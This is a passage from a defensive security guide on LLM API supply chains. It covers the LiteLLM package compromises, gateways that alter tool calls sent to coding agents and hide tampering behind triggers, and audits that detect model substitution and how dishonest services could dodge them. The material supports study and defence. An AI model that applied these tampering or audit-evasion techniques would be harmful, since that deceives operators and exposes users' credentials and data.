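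The insurer can avoid most of the problem by turning off streaming. An observer would then see only the total size of the answer and how long it took. A claims handler who needs a finished draft gains little from watching it appear word by word.

### What a shared cache reveals

Prompt caching creates another timing leak, this time between customers who share a provider's systems. The provider responds faster when the beginning of a prompt is already cached. If customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and use the response time to judge whether someone else recently sent one with the same beginning.

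Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University looked for such sharing in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent a prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same beginning from a second account. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for new prompts, and repeated the test enough times to rule out chance.

Researchers tested 17 providers and found caching at eight. At seven of these, including OpenAI, customers in different organisations shared a cache. They used their own test prompts, so they showed the leak without reading anyone's private text. They told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

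An attacker would struggle to recover a doctor's letter this way because he would have to guess both the instructions that come before it and its opening words. Each guess also enters the cache, which makes it hard to repeat a test. A standard form with one blank would be easier to recover, since the attacker could try a short list of names.

Providers have continued to narrow cache sharing. In February 2026, Anthropic began separating caches on its own API by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. Workspaces within one organisation could previously share a cache.

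This separation may not protect the insurer if the gateway company uses one account and workspace for several customers, because the provider may then treat them all as one tenant and let them share a cache. The insurer can ask the gateway for a separate workspace. It can also begin every prompt with a long random string that only it uses. Its own requests would still benefit from the cache, but other customers couldn't guess the string and so couldn't match its prompts.

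## What risks do client libraries and gateways add between the organisation and the provider?

A doctor's letter passes through an SDK and often a gateway before it reaches the provider, and outsiders wrote both. While the provider can misuse only what the insurer sends it, the SDK runs inside the claims program and can use everything the program can reach, including letters the program never sends.

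### Outside code with inside access

Programmers usually download an SDK as a package, a bundle of ready-made code, from a public site. The main site for Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI). An SDK often needs other packages, which the installer also downloads. All of this code runs on the insurer's machines with the insurer's keys, and probably nobody at the insurer has read it.

A sandbox around the claims program limits where the SDK can send data, but it can't stop the SDK from reading the program's data.

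Even a provider's official SDK carries this risk. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python SDK of the French provider Mistral, in a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. The malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the SDK. LiteLLM, which makes a popular open-source tool for calling many providers, reported that its tool was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly, without loading the SDK. An insurer whose program makes only a few kinds of request could also send them directly, although it would still need a general-purpose package to do so.

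### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

LiteLLM had its own turn twice that year. Its software works both as an SDK inside a program and as a gateway that operators run on their own servers. It is the most widely used open-source gateway, with more than 240 million downloads from the Docker Hub site alone, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

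The March attack began with Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software for security problems. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that on 19 March attackers changed the version labels on Trivy's automated scanning tool to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM's build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, and it ran a malicious one.

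*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two further mistakes. All the steps in LiteLLM's build system shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. The scanner could read those credentials even though it did not need them.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes.

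The second version ran its code every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Because of a bug, each run of the malware started another copy of Python, which ran the malware again. One user's computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to the new package. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI longer.

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. The headline omits the "may", and exposure doesn't mean anyone used the credentials. But the numbers are believable even for a 40-minute attack, because build pipelines often reinstall their packages on every run and take the newest version by default.

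Operators who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were not affected by the March attack. LiteLLM pins the package versions it uses to build that image, so the malicious versions were not included.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps, moved towards short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. *April Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, lists reducing the risk of release tampering among the goals. Six months later, LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published a malicious version.

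*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform, where the agents had a token for proposing code changes on GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so the attacker could change any repository in it. The agents only needed a token that could propose changes in one repository, which would have given the attacker far less access.

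The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models. On 21 October the attacker redirected the release system to a copy of LiteLLM's code under a nearly identical name. The attacker needed the owner's token to do this, because the normal approval rules had blocked an earlier attempt.

Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to release bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from two. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though with more risk of someone noticing.

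The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times below, and the rest come from Jensen and Wang.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the release system |
| 11:39–11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
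| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team becomes aware of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

The package was therefore online for a little under two hours, and the Docker images for about two and a half. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. One build pipeline can download a package many times, so this isn't a count of victims. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

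Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz associates this pattern with LLMjacking.

Like the second March version, this malware ran whenever Python started. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that it also took provider keys from the gateway's database and installed a back door. Changing the stolen keys would not have protected an operator who left the back door in place.

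This time, using the official Docker image did not protect operators. For part of the day, labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images, so an operator who chose the Docker image because of what happened in March could have installed the malware through it.

### What a gateway can do with plain text

A gateway doesn't need to install anything on the insurer's machines to do harm. Liu and colleagues divide the possible attacks into four classes:

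- **Reading secrets.** The gateway copies keys or other sensitive data from the requests that pass through it.
- **Changing a tool call.** It alters the model's answer so that the agent performs a different action.
- **Swapping a software package.** When the model tells a coding agent to install a package, the gateway substitutes a malicious one.
- **Acting only under chosen conditions.** The gateway behaves honestly until a request matches some trigger.

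A swapped package is hard to stop with a domain allowlist. Xie and colleagues explain that the malicious package can have nearly the same name as the real one and come from the same public site, which the allowlist permits. The package also stays on the machine after the operator stops using the gateway.

Liu and colleagues looked for this behaviour on 28 paid gateways, bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers opened an account on each gateway, ran a sandboxed coding agent through it, carried out every tool call that came back and watched the result. They also sent the gateways marked credentials that nobody had any legitimate reason to use.

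| Finding | Gateways |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used conditions to hide the injection | 2 |
| Used the researchers' marked Amazon credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a private key the researchers had planted | 1 |

Theft was therefore more common than tampering. It is also harder to notice, because a gateway that copies a key still returns a normal answer. The researchers could detect theft only when a thief used one of their marked credentials, so they would have missed a gateway that stored the credentials for later.

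The count of nine is also a minimum, because a gateway with a hidden trigger can pass a test. One gateway waited for 50 requests before it changed anything. Another acted only when the agent ran commands without asking its user and the project used the programming language Rust or Go. An insurer that tested either gateway with 20 sample claims would have seen nothing wrong.

An honest gateway company can also expose its customers if it forwards their requests through someone else's server. To test this, the researchers set up poorly protected relay servers as decoys. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts and then became part of working routes to AI models. They carried about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic, including 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex that contained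 99 credentials.

In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. If the decoys had been malicious, no one would have reviewed an altered tool call before it ran on the user's machine. The users probably didn't know where their requests went, since a program has only the address of the first gateway. The insurer should therefore ask its gateway company which other companies handle the traffic.

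### Coding agents behind a dishonest gateway

The 428-gateway study counted dishonest gateways. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026) measured how coding agents respond to one. The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls that ran malicious programs, stole data, installed bad packages or added faulty code. They recorded agents working normally on three programming tasks, then replayed the recordings through a gateway that inserted one harmful call per run.

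The tests covered Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. In the crudest version, the gateway replaced the model's whole answer with the harmful call. In subtler versions, it added the call to a genuine answer, rewrote the explanation to match, or generated a new answer that included the call. None of the four agents blocked any of the calls in any version.

Stricter built-in modes made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to limit the agent to reading, but in this experiment that limit was only an instruction to the model. The harmful call came from the gateway, so the instruction did not prevent it. Some agents ask a second model to review risky commands, but those requests went through the same gateway, which could tamper with the review too. The experiment did not include modes in which a person approves each step.

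The agents usually finished their tasks anyway. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point for two of the four models tested, and by about seven points for the other two. A programmer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The researchers then added outside checks to Claude Code.

| Check | Harmful calls blocked | Share of all blocked calls that were harmless |
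|---|---|---|
| Built-in modes only | 0% | – |
| Allowlist of web domains and package names | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Separate reviewing model, reached without the gateway | 39–64% | 9–53% |

The allowlist could catch only calls that contained the name of a forbidden domain or package, so it could not catch a call that merely added faulty code to a file. The reviewing models did better overall, but in the runs broken down by type of action, the agent's edits to existing files never triggered a review.

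These percentages depend on which harmful calls the researchers chose to write, and they ran each combination only once. The experiment measured whether a call ran, but a sandbox can still limit the damage afterwards. For example, a command meant to steal a key may run but fail to send the key anywhere.

The claims assistant should be easier to protect than a coding agent. It doesn't need to run shell commands or install packages, so the insurer's code can block every tool call except a few, such as reading an estimate or drafting a payment. A dishonest gateway could still change a draft payment. The insurer's check for unfamiliar bank accounts would catch a diverted payment, but no rule would catch a fair payment lowered by €200. The insurer's own programmers face the full risk if they use coding agents through the same gateway.

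### Keeping a malicious release out

Both LiteLLM attacks relied on operators installing new versions automatically. Pinning prevents this because the operator names the exact version of each package and the installer ignores anything newer. An insurer that had pinned LiteLLM to an older version in March or October would not have received the malicious release.

The pin has to cover packages that the insurer did not choose itself. LiteLLM warned in March that other packages, such as tools for building agents, could have installed it because they require it. A lock file covers these packages too, because it records the exact version of every package in a program.

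The software behind a version name can also change while the name stays the same, as happened in the Trivy attack. The installer should therefore also check each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. Docker images have hashes too, and an operator that had specified its image by hash in October, instead of by the "latest" label, would have kept its old image.

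A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the operator approved it. If the insurer had updated its lock file at noon on 21 October, it would have recorded the malware's hash and installed the malware. A signature wouldn't have helped either, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the release. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, so a thief can no longer steal one, but a hijacked release system could presumably still produce a valid signature.

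Waiting before each update covers this gap. PyPI blocked the March versions within an hour and the October version within two, so a delay of even one day would have avoided both. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a delay for the packages LiteLLM itself uses. The delay works only if somebody discovers the problem in the meantime. Researchers constantly look for malicious packages, and one reported the October release within half an hour, but malware that is harder to detect could go unnoticed for longer than the delay.

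Delaying an upgrade is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw. On 15 October, six days before the attack, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to install a fix immediately. Attackers can study a public fix to work out the flaw it repairs, and LiteLLM (2026) warns that AI agents let them do so before users have time to upgrade. The company now plans to release fixes for the most serious flaws through a private channel first.

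The insurer can't follow both pieces of advice at once, so it needs a rule for each case. Routine updates can wait a week. For an urgent fix, someone should check for reports of trouble with that specific version, then install it in a test environment that holds no real keys. If only the insurer's own programs can reach the gateway, the insurer has more time to do this, because most attackers can't reach the flaw.

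### Limiting what a malicious library can take

If a bad release gets through anyway, the insurer can limit what it can reach, for example by running the SDK in a small, separate helper program. The claims program sends the helper the text of each request and gets back the answer. The helper holds a single key, which expires after an hour, and has no access to old claims or the payments system.

The helper program needs its own container, with its own copy of Python and no access to the host's files. The LiteLLM malware searched the whole machine for credentials, so a helper running under the same user account would have exposed nearly as much as running everything in one program. The helper also shouldn't be able to reach the internal address that issues cloud credentials, which the October malware tried to query.

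A short-lived key limits how long a thief can use it. In October, about four and a half hours passed between the upload and the first reported tests of stolen credentials, so a key that expired after one hour would probably have been useless by then. But malware that stays on the machine can steal each new key as it arrives. An egress proxy that adds the real key outside the sandbox is safer, because the SDK never holds that key.

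The same proxy's allowlist would have blocked the theft in both attacks, because the malware sent the stolen data to addresses that looked like LiteLLM's but would not have been on an exact allowlist. The insurer needs this protection on its build servers and programmers' computers as well as on the claims program, since those machines install packages first and often hold more powerful credentials.

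None of this protects the letter inside the request, because the helper has to read it to send it. A malicious SDK could also change the model's answer, just as a gateway can.

### Checking answers, or removing the gateway

Screening tool calls is the main defence against altered answers. The July experiments showed that it works only if the checks don't depend on the gateway. Ordinary code on the insurer's side and a reviewing model with a direct connection to its provider both meet that condition. Liu and colleagues recommend a filter that refuses any tool call it cannot approve, along with a check for unusual answers and a log that nobody can rewrite.

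The log helps the insurer investigate after something goes wrong. It records the answer that arrived, so it can't show whether the provider sent the same one. Help Net Security notes that the other checks have the same limitation.

If the insurer called the provider directly, the gateway couldn't read or change its traffic. But the insurer could no longer switch between providers in one place, and each of its programs would need access to a provider key. It would still depend on the SDK unless it wrote the requests itself.

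| Defence | Keys and files a malicious package could steal | Secrets a gateway could read | Tool calls a gateway could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hash checks | Keeps out releases the operator hasn't approved | No effect | No effect |
| Delayed updates | Avoids malware that someone finds during the wait | No effect | No effect |
| SDK in its own container with one short-lived key | Limits theft to that key and the requests | Shortens the life of a key the gateway reads | No effect |
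| Screening tool calls | No effect | No effect | Blocks calls that break a rule |
| Log of answers | No effect | No effect | Helps to detect tampering afterwards |
| Calling the provider directly | Removes the gateway's software but not the SDK | Prevents it | Prevents it |

An attested gateway, which can prove what code it runs, would also stop its owner from reading or altering the traffic.

### One gateway with every key

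An operator can also run its own gateway, which keeps the convenience without adding another outside company. The gateway is the best place to enforce the insurer's rules because it receives every request in plain text. It can remove personal data, block hosted tools, cap spending and limit each program to the models it needs. The same rules apply automatically to new projects.

The gateway has to hold the keys to every provider the insurer uses. A thief who breaks into it gets all of those keys and any prompts in its logs, rather than just the key used by one program.

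Many operators protect their gateways badly. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan covered only these exposed gateways, which are probably less carefully managed than those inside company networks.

Features that enforce policy can also weaken a gateway. Wiz found that the feature for writing custom checks let a logged-in user take full control of the server. In a separate bug that LiteLLM reported in March, custom checks could make the gateway copy API keys into its logs, exposing them to anyone with access to the logs. An operator should use as few of these features as it can and test each one.

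A gateway is also one more thing that can fail. In September 2026, a fault made one LiteLLM customer's gateway keep a growing record of failed requests until its servers ran out of memory, and the customer lost service in two waves of crashes. In July, another fault broke prompt caching for some customers who used Claude Code through Amazon. The answers were still correct, but the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. A claims desk that relies on one gateway should have a tested way to reach the provider without it.

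A shared store of keys can be breached, as happened to OpenCode Console in October 2026. OpenCode makes a coding agent, and Console is a separate hosted service that lets a team share access to AI models. An administrator saves the team's provider keys in Console, which attaches them to requests, so team members never see them. This is sensible protection against a careless colleague or a stolen laptop.

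Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that on the night of 16 October someone got into an old Console system that OpenCode was about to shut down. The company told affected customers that their saved provider keys might have been exposed. It said that these customers made up 1.4% of Console users, that all of them had linked outside providers, and that the coding agent itself was not involved.

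OpenCode connected the breach to a large-scale distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. If someone uses a customer's key this way, the requests appear to come from the customer, who could face a large bill and trouble with the provider.

An insurer running its own gateway would have avoided this breach, but it could forget an old server as easily as OpenCode did. When it replaces a gateway, it should first create new provider keys for the replacement, then revoke the old ones and confirm that the provider rejects them. An intruder on the old server would then find no working keys. If someone had done this in May, LiteLLM's master key would have been useless by October.

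Until then, the insurer can make each key less useful to a thief. It can give every program a separate provider key with its own spending limit, so that a thief can spend only up to that program's limit and the insurer can tell which program's key was stolen. All requests leave from the gateway's fixed network address, so the provider's IP allowlist can reject requests that use the keys from any other address. Malware running on the gateway could still use them, so the insurer has good reason to keep the gateway off the public internet and limit its outgoing traffic to the providers it serves.

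If the insurer uses a single provider, it may not need a gateway. Its egress proxy can already add the key, check the account and count the tokens, and a second server that reads every doctor's letter would add risk for little benefit. With three or four providers and a dozen programs, one well-maintained gateway is probably safer than storing keys in every program.

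## Can an organisation check which model answered and who could read the request?

Suppose the insurer pays its gateway company for a leading model, and the drafts become less careful. The company may have switched to a cheaper model, or called the right model and then altered its answers. Or the drafts may have worsened for some innocent reason, while an employee of the gateway company reads doctors' letters without changing anything.

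The insurer can test which model answered by comparing behaviour, because models differ in what they know and how they act. It cannot tell from behaviour who read a letter on the way. It needs evidence about the machines that handled the request to establish that, and to prove that nobody altered the answer.

### Testing a model on what it half remembers

Asking a model for its name is a poor way to identify it, because a hidden prompt can supply the answer. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts. Most models can give the height of Everest, and none can reliably give the height of a minor hill. Some questions between these extremes get the same answer every time from one model and different answers from others. That answer can be wrong, because the test checks only whether the service repeats it.

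The test has three stages:

1. The auditor asks the official service, run by the model's own provider, to propose obscure numerical facts. The auditor then asks about each one several times under different settings and keeps only the questions with consistent answers.
2. The auditor puts the remaining questions to the official service again and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers. From this count, the auditor calculates a cautious upper limit on the normal rate of disagreement.
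3. The auditor puts the same questions to the gateway. If the gateway disagrees more often than that limit can plausibly explain, the auditor flags it.

For GPT-5.4, Fang and colleagues kept 317 questions, and the official service gave conflicting answers to about five of them (1.6%). The true rate could be higher, so the test allows for up to 4.1%, the upper limit at 99% confidence. At that rate, 317 questions would produce 13 disagreements on average. The chance of 19 or more is about 6%, and of 20 or more about 4%. The cutoff is 5%, so the gateway fails if it has 20 or more disagreements.

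A substitute would usually exceed that threshold easily. When Fang and colleagues compared four models, the others disagreed with the reference model on 21–56% of such questions. At those rates, 317 questions would produce at least 65 disagreements.

Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense, such as a budget model sold as a flagship. There were no false positives in 16 trials that compared a model with itself. The most expensive model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67 to test once the questions were ready.

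The researchers then tested 28 combinations of model and gateway on six commercial platforms and flagged seven. Six of the seven involved Claude models, and two of the seven were close to the threshold. They also compared cheaper and more expensive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on seven platforms that sold it at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive one on one platform. This pattern fits substitution, but no one outside those companies knows what they were running. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, because it shows only that the answers differ from the official ones.

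### Testing a model on the tools it picks

A claims assistant acts through tool calls, so the tools it chooses may be a more relevant sign of which model it uses. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it picks. They run each of 20 situations 50 times, for 1,000 requests in total.

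The auditor compares how often the official and suspect services choose each tool, and adds up the squared differences. To find out how large a total could arise by chance, the auditor mixes the two sets of results, splits them at random and recalculates the total, repeating this 1,000 times. If the real total is larger than 95% of the random ones, the suspect service fails the test.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment. Those were fairly small models that anyone can download, but the test also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models.

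The test's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms when a service adds its own system prompt. Many services do this while still running the model the customer ordered. Wang and colleagues tried three system prompts on each of five models, and the test raised one false alarm in 15 trials, or 7%. MET, an older test that compares the wording of answers, raised ten. For three of the five models, a system prompt containing a single space made MET report a different model. With only 15 trials, the newer test's true false-alarm rate could be below 1% or as high as 30%.

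Both methods need a trustworthy reference. An insurer that uses a gateway can open a direct account with the provider and compare the responses from each. If the insurer already calls the provider directly, it has nothing independent to compare a closed model with. It can repeat the test each month, which may reveal a change but not which model was answering at the start.

Open-weight models are easier to check because the insurer can run its own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends an ordinary question to the service once and to the local copy many times. The test scores each answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest over many questions, so clustering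 means that something differs.

### When an honest change looks like a substitution

A service can change its behaviour without changing its model, for example by turning off reasoning mode, adjusting how randomly the model picks words or adding instructions. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how existing audits respond to such changes, using an honest coding service that ran the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations.

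Each of the six methods they tried wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. With reasoning switched off, both MET and the test by Zhu and colleagues wrongly flagged it every time. The obscure-facts test did so in 67.5% of audits under one standard reasoning setting. Fang and colleagues had found no false alarms when they varied role prompts, randomness and retrieved documents, but a test that tolerates those changes may still produce false alarms when other settings change.

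Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the setting does alter the model's behaviour and a larger sample makes the difference clearer. A threshold loose enough to pass the honest service would also pass three altered versions of the model, including a compressed one that is cheaper to run. Those versions changed the agent's behaviour less than three of the honest configurations did.

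CertClaim deals with this by making the permitted settings part of the claim. The auditor lists them in what Lu and colleagues call a deployment contract, then runs the genuine model in each one. The suspect service fails only if no single setting on the list fits all the evidence from its behaviour. For example, it would fail if its coding habits matched the genuine model only with reasoning on, but its answers to test questions matched only with reasoning off.

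Lu and colleagues ran tests on 18 combinations of model, agent software and task. CertClaim's false-alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%, allowing for chance, in all 18. It ranked substitutes as more suspicious than honest services in about 99% of comparisons, while no existing method exceeded 77%. AgentProv exceeded the false-alarm limit in all 18, but Lu and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, so their version may differ from the original.

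CertClaim had more trouble with blended models, which average the genuine model's weights with those of a closely related model. Its success also depends on the list of honest settings. If the insurer's gateway adopts an honest setting that isn't listed, the audit may wrongly flag it. If the list is very long, a substitute model is more likely to match an entry. Before testing, the insurer should ask the gateway company which settings it uses, and it should ask again before making an accusation.

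### What a sample can miss

All these tests examine a small share of the traffic. Suppose a gateway sends 1% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. At 400 claims a day and five requests per claim, the insurer would receive about 20 substituted answers daily. Even if the insurer had a check that always identified the model behind a single answer, each check would have a 99% chance of landing on a genuine one, so the chance that 100 checks all miss the substitution is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

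| Share of answers substituted | Chance that 100 perfect checks miss all of them | Perfect checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Real tests are much weaker because each result requires hundreds of answers. In the GPT-5.4 example, a 1% substitution would affect about three of the 317 questions. Even if all three answers were wrong, the number of disagreements would rise from five to eight, far short of 20.

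One version of Fang and colleagues' test asks every question twice to detect partial substitution, where a provider uses a different model for only some requests. In simulations, it detected a cheaper substitute 95% of the time once that model handled 15–34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Substitutes of similar quality had to handle 22–55% to be detected as often. Wang and colleagues' test accepted services even when only half their answers came from the genuine model.

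This arithmetic also depends on the gateway treating test requests like any others. Questions about obscure hills look strange coming from a claims desk, so a dishonest gateway could recognise them as a test and send them to the genuine model. Some malicious gateways already misbehave only when a request meets a hidden condition. If a gateway recognises every test, running more tests will not help the insurer detect the substitution.

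Auditors can make tests harder to recognise, and so harder to evade. Fang and colleagues reworded their questions in several formats and still detected every substitution they tried. An insurer could go further by writing tool-choice tests as invented insurance claims, but it still couldn't tell whether a gateway that passed was supplying the promised model or evading the test.

### Proofs from the provider

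To earn customers' trust, a provider could use cryptographic methods to prove that its computation followed a particular program, without revealing private data such as a model's weights. Proving every answer this way takes a lot of computation, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves only a random sample.

The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the provider from later claiming that it committed to a different model. While answering each request, the provider records the scores the model gave to possible next tokens and returns a commitment to those scores with the answer.

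An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. The auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving an answer. The provider must show that the answer follows from the recorded scores, and prove how far those scores were from the ones the model it committed to produces at full precision. Small gaps are normal because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, but a cheaper model leaves much larger gaps.

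In the experiments, the check caught a substituted model in at least 42% of audited requests. Running the right model with less precise arithmetic was harder to detect, and the check caught it in as few as 1.3%. Guo and colleagues estimate that the check would wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000.

They suggest auditing 3,000 requests a day and raising an alarm at four flagged answers. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the check catches 1% of the cheating it examines, the chance of an alarm is at least 30% a day. The provider would almost certainly be caught within a month. The design assumes cheating on at least 10% of requests, because a provider that wants to save money has to cheat often. If the provider cheated on only 1%, the same calculation gives an alarm on fewer than one day in a thousand, so a provider that targeted a single customer for reasons other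 than saving money could go unnoticed.

The insurer can't run this audit without the provider, which has to publish the commitment, change its software to record the scores and produce proofs on demand. The provider also has to keep the records, about a kilobyte per token for the largest models, until the deadline for requesting an audit. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of zero data retention. Normal service slowed by no more than 1%, but producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. Although Guo and colleagues designed the system to work without protected graphics processors, their prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, so it still depended on trusted hardware.

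*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to give every answer a proof that anyone can check without trusting a chip maker. An ordinary computer can verify a proof in about ten milliseconds, but producing one for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. By default, the proof tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. Song argues that it still catches the usual ways a provider might save money, such as sending a whole request to a smaller model. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work to produce.

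A lighter approach, described in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), hides a statistical pattern in the reasoning summary that some services show beside an answer. A small add-on, trained for each model, makes the model favour a secret set of words in its summaries. An auditor with the key can then check which model wrote a summary. The provider has to install the add-on, and could still use one model for the summary and another for the answer.

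### Checking the gateway's code before sending anything

The insurer can avoid much of this guesswork at the gateway by checking the code that handles its requests. With AEGIS, the attested gateway from Xie and colleagues, the insurer verifies the enclave (the protected area that handles the plain text) in three steps:

1. **Measure the code.** The gateway company publishes the source code for the enclave and records each release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. The insurer's engineers review the code, build it themselves and calculate a hash of the result. This hash is called the measurement, and the insurer stores it.
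2. **Bind the encryption key to the code.** At the start of a session, a small program on the insurer's side sends the enclave a random number. The hardware returns a signed attestation containing the measurement of the running code, the random number and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate. The random number shows that the attestation is new, and the certificate links it to the key that will encrypt this connection.
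3. **Verify before sending.** The insurer's program checks the signature, confirms that debugging is off and compares all three values with the ones it expects. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

Some other attested gateways let the customer verify an answer only after it arrives, by which time the gateway has already received the request.

Xie and colleagues kept the trusted code to 851 lines so that a customer could realistically read it. Logins, billing and account selection run outside the enclave and never handle the text. To test how easy the code was to review, the researchers planted ten flaws in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

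The gateway adds about 6 ms to a small request, while the model takes roughly a second to answer. It adds 183 ms to a 4 MB request, which is about the size of one with photographs.

AEGIS also prevents the gateway company from swapping the model. The insurer's request names the model, and the enclave forwards the request unchanged to one of a few fixed addresses. But Xie and colleagues assume that the provider at that address is honest. A dishonest provider could run a different model. One of the three services in the prototype, OpenRouter, is itself a gateway, so an insurer that chose it would rely on another company that can read the text.

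The gateway company can still see the size and timing of the encrypted traffic. Xie and colleagues warn that the company is better placed than an outside eavesdropper to reconstruct streamed answers from these patterns, because it sees every connection and can practise on traffic whose contents it already knows. The insurer therefore has another reason to turn off streaming.

### Running the model in protected hardware

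If the provider's staff must also be unable to read a letter, the model itself has to run in protected hardware, which is called confidential inference. On an ordinary server, prompts and answers are held in memory as plain text while the model runs, and anyone with enough control of the machine can read them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the combination that many services use, in which Intel's TDX protects the processor and its memory, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the graphics processors and the links between them.

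Several companies offered confidential inference in late 2026. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that advertise it. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) reported in September that the Canadian AI company Cohere had added it to a service that gives each customer separate machines. The German company Edgeless Systems (2026) sells a service called Privatemode AI to European governments and health organisations. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its devices, to protected NVIDIA processors.

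The largest providers were further behind. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing confidential inference. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes a design that would protect customers' data and the model's weights. An insurer that wanted confidential inference immediately would probably have had to give up its preferred model.

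According to Miller, when a provider does this properly, outsiders can read the published source code, compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation, and consult public logs of which code ran on which day. Cohere plans to publish its complete serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. Until it does, customers can learn from an attestation which build is running, but not what that build does.

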